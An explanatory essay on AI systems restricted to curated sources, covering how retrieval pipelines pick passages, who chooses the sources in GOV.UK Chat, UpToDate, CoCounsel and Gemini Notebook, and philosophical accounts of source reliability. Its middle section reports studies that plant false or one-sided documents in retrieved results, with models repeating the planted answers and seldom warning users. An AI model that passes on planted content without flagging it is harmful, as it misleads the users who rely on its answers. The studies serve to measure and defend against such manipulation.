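# Who decides what counts as trustworthy in AI systems restricted to chosen sources

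## How an AI system limited to chosen sources works

A retrieval-constrained system is an AI system that may draw its evidence only from documents or websites that someone has chosen. Governments, medical publishers and legal database companies run such systems in 2026, and anyone with a folder of PDFs can set one up in a few minutes. Most combine a search engine with a language model, a program that has learned to write by processing very large amounts of text. The chosen sources are called the corpus, and the person or body that decides what enters, stays in or leaves it is called the curator.

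People restrict an AI system's sources because they want answers they can check and vouch for. The restriction also lets the curator, who chooses the sources, decide questions that the model or its user would otherwise settle, such as whose expertise counts and which sides of a dispute are represented. Choosing sources is therefore a small part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. How much the curator controls depends on how the system turns the sources into an answer.

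### What the model learned and what it receives

A language model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can open the weights and delete a particular claim, and the weights stop changing when training ends. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a separate store of documents that people can read, date, add and delete. For each question, the software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, call the weights "parametric memory" and the documents "non-parametric memory", and list the ability to update the documents without retraining as one of the method's main benefits.

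The method got its name in 2020, but the idea is older. *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the question-answering contests that the Text REtrieval Conference held from 1999 to 2007. Many entries already reworded the question, fetched passages from a large collection, pulled out an answer and checked it against the text. Language models added fluent prose and a great deal of information from their training, which is a drawback for anyone who wants answers from the chosen documents alone.

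Operators mostly try to keep the model's own knowledge out of answers by instruction. The British government instructs the model in its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, to ignore its training data, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the tool from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The instruction doesn't delete that knowledge, so some of it may still get into answers. In *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens in UpToDate Expert AI, a medical assistant instructed to use only the publisher's own articles. They asked it 1,066 medical questions and broke the answers into 15,681 claims. Of these, 608, or 3.9 percent, possibly came from the model's own knowledge. The test has a false alarm rate of 1 to 4 percent, so the true figure may be close to zero, and some of the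 608 claims were correct. The company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that a well-built system keeps close to its documents most of the time.

### From documents to an answer

The curator's most obvious role is collecting the documents. GOV.UK Chat draws on about 100,000 of the more than 700,000 pages on the government's website, according to DSIT. A filter removes whole types of document, mainly those likely to contain personal data, as well as content that the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot.

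Engineers then cut each document into passages called chunks, because a paragraph matches a question more precisely than a long manual does. If the chunks are too small, an exception can end up in a different chunk from the rule it qualifies. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team splits pages at their headings and keeps the headings with the text. The 100,000 pages come to roughly 700,000 chunks.

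Next, a separate neural network called an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers called a vector. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the system can match a question about financial earnings to a passage about quarterly revenue. The engineers choose the embedding model, but the people who trained it have already decided what counts as similar. The Government Digital Service tried several and chose Amazon's Titan, partly for its quality and partly for its efficiency.

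When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and scores the chunks against it. The usual score is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Some systems then use a slower, more accurate model to compare the question with each of the top-scoring chunks and sort them again. These scores measure whether a passage is on topic. Reliability, roughly how far a source's way of working makes its claims likely to be true, affects the ranking only if someone adds it. The Government Digital Service built a similar editorial judgement into its ranking code when it reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and, with its content designers, weighted the types so that more current and relevant material would rank higher.

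The model receives only the top few chunks, typically three to five, and the engineers set that number. It writes an answer from them, following the operator's instructions, and attaches references. The model also determines which passages to rely on and how to word any conflict between them.

When the passages do not contain an answer, the system should abstain, which means telling the user that the answer is not in its corpus. The operator decides how readily it does so. GOV.UK Chat may give a partial answer that acknowledges the gap and points to the nearest guidance, or no answer at all. It also sorts questions before the search and checks answers afterwards, so it can refuse for reasons unrelated to gaps in the corpus.

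Oche and colleagues express the core of the process as a sum, which in simplified notation reads:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{d \in D} s(d \mid q) \cdot g(a \mid q, d)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is a possible answer, $D$ is the set of retrieved passages, and $d$ is one of those passages. The first factor, $s$, is the probability that the search picks a given passage, and the second, $g$, is the probability that the model writes that answer once it has the passage. For a document outside the corpus, $s$ is zero, so the document adds nothing to the sum, however good it is. The same is true of a document that the curator admitted but that ranks too low to be retrieved. Many working systems instead put all the top passages into the model's input together, but they still leave out both kinds of document.

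### Five documents and one question

In an invented example, an association that rents out garden plots gives its members an assistant with five short documents. A member asks, "May I light a bonfire on my plot in August?" The embedding model in this example produces only two numbers per text (real ones produce hundreds or more), and it converts the question to (0.9, 0.4).

| Document | Vector | Score |
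|---|---|---|
| Site rules, 2019: fires allowed after 6 p.m., all year | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.93 |
| Amendment, 2025: no fires from June to September | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.92 |
| Town leaflet: burn only dry material | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.85 |
| Guide to composting | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.44 |
| Water charges | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.13 |

The software passes the top three (the old rules, the amendment and the leaflet) to the model. A competent model answers no and cites the amendment.

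Now suppose the curator removes the amendment, perhaps by oversight. The composting guide moves up to third place, and the answer becomes yes, after six o'clock, with dry material only. The references to the 2019 rules and the leaflet are both accurate, and a member who clicks on them will find that they support the answer. The system has no reason to abstain, because it found a passage that answers the question. If the curator also removed the 2019 rules, the system should say that it has no source on whether fires are allowed, and the member would be better off than with the confident yes.

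Even with all five documents in place, an engineer could produce the same wrong answer by sending only one passage to the model. That passage would come from the 2019 rules, which rank first by a hundredth of a point.

### Four degrees of restriction

A promise of "trusted sources" can mean quite different things, depending on how firmly the limit holds.

With a closed corpus, the software can search only one stored collection. With an enforced allow-list, the curator names permitted sites on the live web, and the software discards results from any other site before they reach the model. An allow-list is looser because a new page on a listed site can reach the model without the curator having read it.

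A curator can also suggest the same list by naming its sites in the model's instructions as ones to prefer. The model can still cite anything it finds, so the effect may be slight. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* that a suggested list raised the share of citations to listed sites only from 12 to 21 percent. In open web search there is no list, and the search engine's ranking and the model's own selection determine which sources are used.

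Only the closed corpus and the enforced allow-list exclude a source because it isn't on the list. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar distinction in modern retrieval systems between "soft intent", which the software matches by meaning, and "hard constraints", which it enforces.

It can take some reading to find out which side of that line a product is on. Thomson Reuters' *May's CoCounsel Legal Releases* (2026) announced that the web search in CoCounsel Legal, an assistant for lawyers, puts results from expert-vetted sources first for American users. A Japanese list of questions and answers, Thomson Reuters' *Web search スキル* (2026), says that the search does not block untrusted sites and that customers cannot confine it to the trusted ones. The search does block Russian and Chinese internet addresses. This is a block-list, the reverse of an allow-list, because it lets in everything except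 what someone has named. Users cannot count on the search to abstain either, since it may still generate an unreliable response when there is too little information, according to Thomson Reuters' help page *Skill: Web Search*.

### Who picks the sources in systems now in use

GOV.UK Chat opened to users of the government's app on 14 May 2026, as the Government Digital Service announced in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Two decisions determine its closed corpus: the government decides what guidance to publish, and the Government Digital Service decides which kinds of page the assistant may search. In the official record from October 2025, DSIT names the models, gives the page counts and the grounds for leaving documents out, and mentions a detailed paper on how the filter works. However, it enters "N/A" under "Data completeness and representativeness". The Government Digital Service's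 later account mentions the weights for document types but doesn't give their values. It also describes guidance across "hundreds of thousands of pages", so either the corpus has grown since the record or the newer figure is imprecise.

In medicine, UpToDate Expert AI draws on articles produced by its own curator, Wolters Kluwer. The company's *Clinical intelligence for the entire care continuum* reports that more than 7,600 clinicians write and edit over 13,000 topics. Their names and credentials appear on the content, so a reader who distrusts an answer can find out who is responsible for the article it came from. The company also publishes its editorial process, from the appearance of a new study through peer review and the grading of recommendations to publication. Subscribers can write to the editors using a button on every clinical topic page.

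OpenEvidence, another assistant for physicians, builds its corpus from other people's work, some of it under contract. *Wiley and OpenEvidence Partner to Deliver Trusted Research to Physicians* (2026) sets out the terms under which the publisher Wiley agreed to license over 400 journals and books, as well as the Cochrane Library's systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question. OpenEvidence tells users about selection mostly through labels on the references, which its page *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains. "New Research" means the study was published within the last year. "Top Journal" means a highly regarded journal, and the page gives *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* as examples but no criterion. "Highly Relevant" is based on a proprietary algorithm. The labels give a physician some idea of why a source was included, but they don't explain why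 a study is missing.

CoCounsel, an AI system for lawyers, restricts sources much more tightly in its Deep Research tool than in its web search. Deep Research plans a series of searches in Westlaw, a legal database maintained by more than 1,200 attorney-editors, and gives the user a log of the questions it pursued and the sources it consulted, according to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?* The tool draws "exclusively" on Westlaw content, and staff test it with 150 to 200 questions with known answers after each change to the model, according to Thomson Reuters' *From authority to insight*. One of the specialists who grade the answers would like it to use more treatises and restatements, the scholarly works that set out and organise the law. LexisNexis's rival product, Protégé, gives customers more choice, letting them combine the company's database, the open web and their firm's own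 files as they like, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI* (2025).

In Google's Gemini Notebook, the user chooses the sources. The tool was called NotebookLM until July 2026 and has more than 30 million users, according to *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026). A user without a paid plan can load up to 50 sources into a notebook and select which of them a given chat may use. Google still has some part in the selection. The tool can search the web for a topic and list results to import, and the user can accept them all (Google, *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*). It also may not answer from a source whose language triggers a safety flag, even if the material is historical. Google's *Learn about NotebookLM* lists this as one reason for a missing answer, along with the more common one that the sources don't contain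 the information.

Whether a notebook's answers come only from the user's chosen sources depends on where the user opens it and which features they use. Chat responses "only use data from your sources", according to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, but the same help page describes newer, experimental features that can search the web. A notebook opened in the general Gemini app can also use web search and any other Gemini tool, according to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*. A student who has chosen twelve readings may therefore get an answer based only on those readings in Gemini Notebook, but one that draws on the open web in the Gemini app.

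## What the choice of sources decides and what it leaves to the model

Companies that train language models settle, partly on purpose and partly by accident, how those models treat disputed questions. Training affects which evidence carries weight, whether an answer takes a side, and how readily the model admits that it doesn't know. The argument that a curator takes over some of these decisions has four steps:

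1. The answer of a retrieval-constrained system depends on the documents it retrieves.
2. The system cannot retrieve a document that is outside its corpus.
3. Choosing the documents takes judgements that accuracy alone does not settle.
4. So the curator decides part of what the model's makers would otherwise decide through training.

The second step holds by design for a closed corpus or an enforced allow-list. The first step holds only to the extent that models rely on the documents they are given. If models mostly ignored those documents, it would hardly matter who chose them.

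### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Researchers usually measure this dependence by giving a model a document that is wrong about something the model gets right unaided. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran such a test on 14 models with 418 factual questions. Each model could search the web freely, but the researchers replaced the right answer in the results with a plausible wrong one. For example, a model searching for the current German chancellor might get results naming Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.

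On average, the models repeated the planted answer in 68 percent of the runs in which it appeared in their search results. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still repeated it 56 percent of the time. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. The models repeated implausible answers much less often. They repeated invented names and absurd numbers 37 percent of the time, and answers that belonged to a different question (such as "11" for the chancellor) 13 percent of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, stronger models tested on some of the questions, repeated plausible wrong answers about half the time and abandoned a third or more of the answers they had right. When a model passed on false content from a search or a calculation, it warned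 the user in only 4.2 percent of its final answers.

Models are even less likely to reject a false source when the subject is new to them. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models short passages about news events with a false answer planted in them, and allowed the models to answer from their own knowledge instead. On events from before the end of training, o4-mini accepted the false answer 34 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 43 percent, and three other models about 80 percent. On later events, the six models tested accepted it 72 to 94 percent of the time, and none could answer more than a tenth of the questions from memory. When told to use only the passage, which is close to how GOV.UK Chat works, they accepted it 88.5 to 95 percent of the time. People often build a curated corpus for recent or specialist material, where the model has almost no knowledge of its own to check a document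 against.

The operator's instructions matter on familiar subjects too. In one prompt, Lai and Huang told the models to check whether the passage was trustworthy but to treat it as the main source. On the earlier events, this raised GPT-5.1's acceptance of false answers from 43 to 75 percent. In another, they warned that the passage might mislead and told the models to give priority to their own knowledge. This recovered between 82 and 99 percent of the correct answers lost under the first prompt. An operator who wants answers only from vetted documents can't use the second prompt, because it tells the model to put what it learned in training ahead of those documents.

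Earlier experiments seemed to disagree about how often models follow a document over their own memory. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models kept to their memory 47 percent of the time, while in 2024 Xie and colleagues found that models followed the document 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The 2021 test only swapped one name for another in a passage, whereas the 2024 test used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. Documents in a vetted collection are usually fluent and coherent, so the 96 percent figure is probably the better guide to how models treat them.

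### What the model adds, and when it declines to answer

Models sometimes add material from memory or refuse to answer, whatever the corpus contains. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that every model did better when the supplied text agreed with what the model had learned in training, even on tasks that called for using the text alone. Wolters Kluwer's test of UpToDate Expert AI, by contrast, found little sign of the model's own knowledge in the answers. The two results are compatible because medical articles probably agree with most of what a model has learned about medicine, so a claim from memory will often match the documents and go unnoticed.

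Models don't reliably refuse when their sources lack the answer. Lai and Huang also tested models with passages that didn't contain the answer. On questions about events after the models' training ended, Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained 81 percent of the time but GPT-4.1-mini only 27 percent, although it could answer fewer than 5 percent of these questions from memory. The instructions allowed the models to use their own knowledge, and stricter instructions would reduce guessing. Still, leaving a document out of a corpus guarantees only that the system won't retrieve it, and the model may guess instead.

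### When the documents are true but one-sided

A careful curator wouldn't deliberately fill a corpus with falsehoods, so a test with true documents is closer to the curator's situation. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 210 contested questions on 42 topics in areas such as public policy and technology ethics. They added documents arguing for only one side to the collection. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after resolving their disagreements, judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources.

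Claude Opus 4.8 then answered each question from the five passages that ranked highest. A second model marked each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers took the average:

| Documents added per topic | Share of the topic's pro and con documents | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
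| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points. Comparing the two columns removes the effect of any leaning the model already had. With seven documents per topic, switching the side they argued for moved the average by 0.70 on a scale from −1 to +1. Four models from other companies shifted in the same directions, though Gemma 4 moved much less when the added documents were opposed. The shares are small because they are calculated from every document on the topic, but the model reads only five passages, and a few closely matching documents can supply most of those.

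The researchers simulated an attacker, but a model has no way to distinguish a collection skewed by malice from one skewed by careless collecting. They also compared two remedies. With seven documents added, an instruction to weigh both sides reduced the scores only to +0.256 and −0.291. Replacing the passages with two supporting, two opposing and one neutral, without the instruction, brought them to +0.153 and +0.038. Both remedies together left almost no slant. Changing the passages therefore reduced the slant more than instructing the model did.

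Even when the documents are balanced, the model still decides much of what goes into the answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,907 questions about American politics, each with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They broke the reference answers drawn from each article into about 71,400 facts and labelled about 5,200 of them as slanted, meaning that including the fact could sway a reader even though it may be true. When eight models answered 500 of the questions, their answers included 41 to 66 percent of each side's slanted facts and 35 to 54 percent of the facts without a slant.

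A model discards much of what it reads, and the curator does not decide which facts it keeps. But the experiment gives little evidence that this selection favours one side. On the full set of questions, right-leaning slant carried over into the answers slightly more often than centrist slant, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but the gap was not statistically significant for any single model. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted. Asking the models for neutrality, or training them towards it, mostly made the answers cover less.

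### When the documents disagree

A large corpus will contain documents that contradict each other, and the curator's decision to admit them does not determine which one prevails. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied such conflicts using invented people, places and organisations, so that no model could rely on memory. The researchers gave thirteen open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each version, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

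Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Yet showing the social media account's table twice made every model favour it over the government's. The repetition itself had this effect, because the models still favoured the government when two accounts were named above a single table. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repeated documents carry less weight once the evidence openly conflicts, although they still carry some. A curator who includes five copies of the same press release may therefore unintentionally determine which side of a dispute a model favours.

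Keeping or removing the publisher's name from each passage could also change a model's answer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which 12 models chose between news stories or research papers with the same content but different sources. Several had strong, predictable preferences, and telling them to ignore the source had little effect. Some preferences were sensible. Overall, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 percent of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine and 19 percent when they were about computer vision. Others depended arbitrarily on how a source was labelled. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when it was identified by name and 53 percent when it was identified by its X handle.

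Telling the model which sources are unreliable helps only a little. When Yang, Song and colleagues labeled altered search results "Low" reliability and told six models to consider the label, the models repeated the planted answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent without a label. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models used a source's date more dependably than its stated reliability, and they generally did better when the most recent source came last. If labels have so little effect, a curator who doubts a source has much more influence by leaving it out than by labeling it.

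This gives some support to the objection that the curator doesn't control the answer, because ranking and wording shape it. The user's wording matters too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political questions and found that swapping one side's term for the other's moved the answer by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Among the open-weight models, the swap reversed the model's side in 17 percent of comparisons. The experiment varied the questions, not a document collection, so the effect may be smaller when a model has to answer from documents. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. Its system searched for evidence on 500 claims using text that a model had deliberately slanted. The slant substantially changed which documents the system retrieved, but it hardly changed the verdicts on the claims.

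The curator shares control with the engineers, who decide how documents are ranked, and with the user, who words the question. But ranking and wording affect only the use of documents that the curator has admitted.

Engineers can also decide what the system does when sources disagree. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) estimates how strongly each passage supports each possible answer and how much of the passage's weight remains uncommitted. Suppose one passage puts 0.8 on an answer and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while a second does the same for an incompatible answer. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The classical way of combining such evidence discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives each answer 0.44 and leaves only 0.11 uncommitted. EVIDENTIALRAG can instead add the whole conflict to the uncommitted share, bringing it to 0.68. Depending on that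 share, the system answers directly, explains that the sources disagree, or abstains. On ambiguous questions, it resolved 51 percent of conflicts, against 35 percent for an established method, though both figures come from older models.

### What accuracy does not settle

The claim about judgement needs testing on different kinds of question, because a curator could reply that they simply admit whatever is accurate. This reply works best for questions of fact. Whether a drug helps patients with COVID-19 has a right answer, which large trials can establish. The curator still has to judge whether laboratory studies, small early trials and newspaper reports are reliable enough to admit, but later evidence can prove that judgement wrong.

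Even so, documents about a question of fact can carry ideology as well as facts. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) identified three ideological discourses in 1,117 articles on COVID-19 treatment and measured how closely models' answers resembled them. It compared answers at different temperatures, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. The resemblance was greatest at moderate temperatures and dropped at low ones. An engineer can therefore weaken it by lowering the temperature, without changing the corpus.

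Accuracy is much less help in choosing sources on a question of policy, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. One study may measure air quality, another shop takings, and a third the cost to low-paid people who drive to work. All three can be accurate, so which of them a corpus needs depends on whose interests the curator thinks the answer should take into account.

On a moral question, such as whether a doctor may help a patient to die, a curator can check that a document reports a religious teaching or a philosopher's argument correctly. The curator must still judge whether to include doctors' associations, churches, disability groups or moral philosophers, and in what proportion. Giving them equal shares is also a judgement. The mix of two supporting, two opposing and one neutral passage seems reasonable for assisted dying, but it would mislead anyone asking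 about a drug that had shown no benefit in any large trial. Schuster and colleagues likewise write that there is no "perfect, context-free source hierarchy" to which models should conform. They generally favour trusting institutions, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than the official view.

Many questions of fact therefore need little judgement beyond checking accuracy, while questions of policy and morals need much more. Some narrow technical corpora hold no contested values. If a corpus consists of the manual for a water pump, the curator only has to make sure it is the right edition. But a corpus can look technical and still contain disputed judgements. Yang, Dong and colleagues mention LLMind Chat, a medical assistant restricted to ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.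 Such a classification has to draw a line between illness and ordinary behaviour, and some researchers publicly opposed the decision to list gaming disorder in ICD-11. An assistant limited to ICD-11 would present that decision as settled.

### How much of the decision moves to the curator

It remains to be shown that the model's makers would otherwise have made these decisions. One could object that they had already selected the training data, so the curator only adds a second selection. There is evidence for the first selection. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same version of Meta's Llama, one trained further by Meta and the other by DeepSeek. The two models differed markedly in which sources they preferred, so a company's training choices affect which sources its model favours, whether or not anyone intended it. The researchers also found that models with strong preferences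 tend to rank sources alike, and suggest that overlapping web training data may be the cause.

Open search is not a neutral alternative either. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that Bing and DuckDuckGo return more right-leaning sources than Google. If training and search engines already determined which sources count, a curator who overrides them is taking over an existing decision. But the curator's decision applies to one system instead of every product built on the model, and the curator can reverse it quickly.

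The curator decides most of the substance of answers when the corpus is closed and the subject is recent or specialist, because the model can barely contradict a document there. Examples would be GOV.UK Chat answering a question about a new benefit rule, or CoCounsel's Deep Research answering one about a recent judgment. The curator decides less on subjects the model knows well, and how much less depends heavily on the operator's instructions. On contested questions, the curator strongly influences which way answers lean, but the model still picks the facts and the wording.

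An enforced allow-list gives the curator less control over what counts as trustworthy, because the curator chooses publishers and the search engine then chooses among their pages. A list that the instructions merely suggest gives the curator very little control, as the test by Einarsson and colleagues showed. In Gemini Notebook, the user has most of that control. In all of these arrangements, the model's makers and the operator who writes the instructions still largely decide which requests the model refuses and whether it tells the user that two sources disagree.

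## What it means for a source to be trustworthy

A curator who calls a source trustworthy may mean that its facts are usually right, but people also use the word for sources that are official, neutral or simply famous. Source reliability concerns only the facts. It is how far a source's way of working makes its claims on a given subject, at a given time, likely to be true. For a source $s$, a subject $k$ and a time $t$, it can be written as a probability:

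$$R(s, k, t) = P(\text{claim is true} \mid s \text{ publishes it about } k \text{ at time } t)$$

A source's methods matter because a good record can be luck. If sixteen pundits each predict four elections by tossing a coin, on average one will get all four right, and that pundit's fifth prediction will still be a coin toss. A newspaper that sends reporters, looks for a second witness and prints corrections gives readers a reason to expect it to keep being right.

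### What reliability is not

A source's reliability is a reason to believe a claim that nobody has checked yet, but a much weaker reason once somebody has. It can't establish whether any single claim is true. A source with a reliability of 0.95 that publishes 200 claims will get about ten of them wrong, and a rumour site will sometimes be right.

A tax office's page on the filing deadline is authoritative because the office sets the deadline. If the same page adds that a new form saves people time, that is an ordinary factual claim, and the office has an interest in people believing it. An assistant restricted to government pages is therefore more reliable when it explains a rule than when it describes how well the rule works.

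A source can also be biased but reliable. A campaign group may measure river pollution carefully because it expects the water company to challenge every figure. A newsletter with no opinions may be less reliable if it reprints press releases without checking them. But the campaign group may leave out the rivers that are getting cleaner, and the definition doesn't account for this because it covers only what a source publishes.

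Relevance, popularity and being up to date are easier to measure than reliability, so people tend to use them as substitutes for it. A search engine can score how well a passage fits a question, but Einarsson and colleagues found in their Icelandic test that a good fit did not indicate whether an answer's web sources were sound. Popularity shows that people read a source, but they may read it for entertainment. A careful article about last year's tax rates was accurate when it was published but misleads a reader now, and a newly published report may be only a rumour.

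### Why a rating needs a unit, a subject and a date

A state broadcaster might publish 1,000 reports a month, 800 about weather and sport and 200 about its own government. If 98 percent of the first group and half of the second are accurate, about 88 percent of all its reports are accurate, and a curator who rates the whole outlet will probably admit it. A user who then asks about a corruption inquiry gets an answer from the government reports, only half of which are accurate. Rating each section separately would let the curator admit the weather and sport reports and exclude those about the government.

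Even a section of a source can be too large a unit to rate. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) concede that rating a whole website assumes everything on it is equally good, which is "rarely (and perhaps never) the case". Poor sites often reprint articles from better ones, such as the Associated Press. People rate whole sites anyway, because checking each article takes far too much time and money.

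The date matters most when a source changes owners. Suppose a trade journal for heating engineers has tested boilers honestly for twenty years. In 2025 one of its advertisers, a boiler manufacturer, buys it, and the journal stops publishing negative reviews. A rating from 2024 is now too high for the new reviews, and one from 2026 would be too low for the old ones. The curator needs a rating for the period when each article appeared, and also for its subject, since the journal's reports on building regulations may be as good as ever.

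It is less clear how often a source's trustworthiness changes. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, combined ratings made between 2019 and 2025, and cite earlier research suggesting that a news outlet's accuracy and political leaning seldom change. They accept that this may not hold after an outlet changes owner or editorial line.

### Choosing between experts without being one

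Most curators have to judge sources in fields they don't know well. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the general form of this problem, in which two apparent experts disagree and a layperson has to decide which to believe without first becoming an expert. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) distinguishes people with a reputation for expertise from real experts, who hold a substantial body of true beliefs about their field and can use it to answer new questions. A layperson looking for a real expert mostly has reputations to go on.

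Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice decide which expert to trust. Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that none of them works when a dispute is serious.

One way a layperson can judge experts is by how they argue. Someone who can't follow the technical points may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater knowledge and warns that polish is easily mistaken for it. Levy thinks the sign is nearly worthless in public disputes because a well-prepared lobbyist will usually outperform a scientist who debates poorly.

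Agreement from other experts looks more solid, but Goldman shows that it counts only if those experts are at least partly independent. Let $H$ be the disputed claim and suppose that expert X accepts it. If a second expert, Y, accepts it as well, this adds support only if

$$P(Y \text{ accepts } H \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ accepts } H \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

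Suppose X would accept $H$ with probability 0.8 if $H$ were true and 0.2 if it were false. A layperson who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80 percent, after learning that X accepts $H$. If Y is equally good and worked separately, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If Y simply accepts whatever X accepts, the two probabilities in the formula are both 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many such followers are added.

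Levy accepts the point about independence but argues that laypeople lack the knowledge to apply it. Scientists routinely and rightly depend on one another because they share data, instruments and theories. Telling healthy dependence from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field. People who deny climate change exploit this difficulty when they dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink.

The layperson might turn to those who assess experts, including the universities and professional bodies that award credentials. Levy argues that the layperson then faces the same problem in deciding which assessors to trust. In long disputes, both sides can also include people with excellent credentials. For example, those who set out to spread doubt about established science found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences.

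Evidence of interests and biases is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Levy replies that each side in a dispute accuses the other of having interests. Climate scientists need grants and want prestige. Levy doesn't believe this corrupts them as oil money corrupts their opponents, but a layperson who seriously wonders has no way to weigh the two influences.

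Goldman thinks track records are the most promising way for a layperson to identify experts. In 2000 an ordinary person could not have known whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see whose prediction was right. After seeing enough correct predictions, a layperson can recognise an expert without understanding how the expert makes them. Levy objects that many successes are harder to see. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not that the old ones needed replacing. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about whether lockdowns did more good than harm, so a layperson can't use the outcome to choose between them.

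Levy claims that these five kinds of evidence only extend trust people already have, without denying that people use them and gain knowledge by doing so. Someone who uses credentials to find experts will find more good ones or more bad ones, depending on whether the institutions they already trust are good or bad.

This seems right about long-running public disputes, but a curator's ordinary work is easier. Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up the track records of expert witnesses. A curator can spend months checking track records, or can pay specialists to judge the sources, as Wolters Kluwer does in medicine. Levy's argument still applies to the choice of specialists, because the curator has to start by trusting somebody and may struggle to persuade a critic who trusts somebody else.

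### Measuring reliability

Several organisations rate news websites mainly on their editorial practices. NewsGuard, an American company, applies nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. It gives each site a score out of 100, and researchers commonly treat sites scoring below 60 as unreliable, as in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, rates sites on factual reporting and political leaning.

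Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites and found that every pair agreed to some extent, which suggests that the ratings are not arbitrary. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The raters agree more about which sites are worse than others than about how bad they are. For example, Common Dreams, a left-wing site, got 0.75 out of 1 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a panel of eight professional fact-checkers. A cutoff of 0.60 would exclude 80 percent of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29 percent of those rated by another organisation, Ad Fontes Media, partly because the fact-checkers' list included many fake news sites. A curator who turns a set of ratings into an allow-list still has to choose a cutoff, because the ratings don't supply one.

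Ordinary readers can judge news sources well as a group. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which people's ratings followed their politics, but the combined ratings of both political sides closely matched the experts'. However, Nieman Lab, which covers research on journalism, reported that most of the agreement came from the very low marks that readers and fact-checkers both gave to fake and highly partisan sites. The two groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets.

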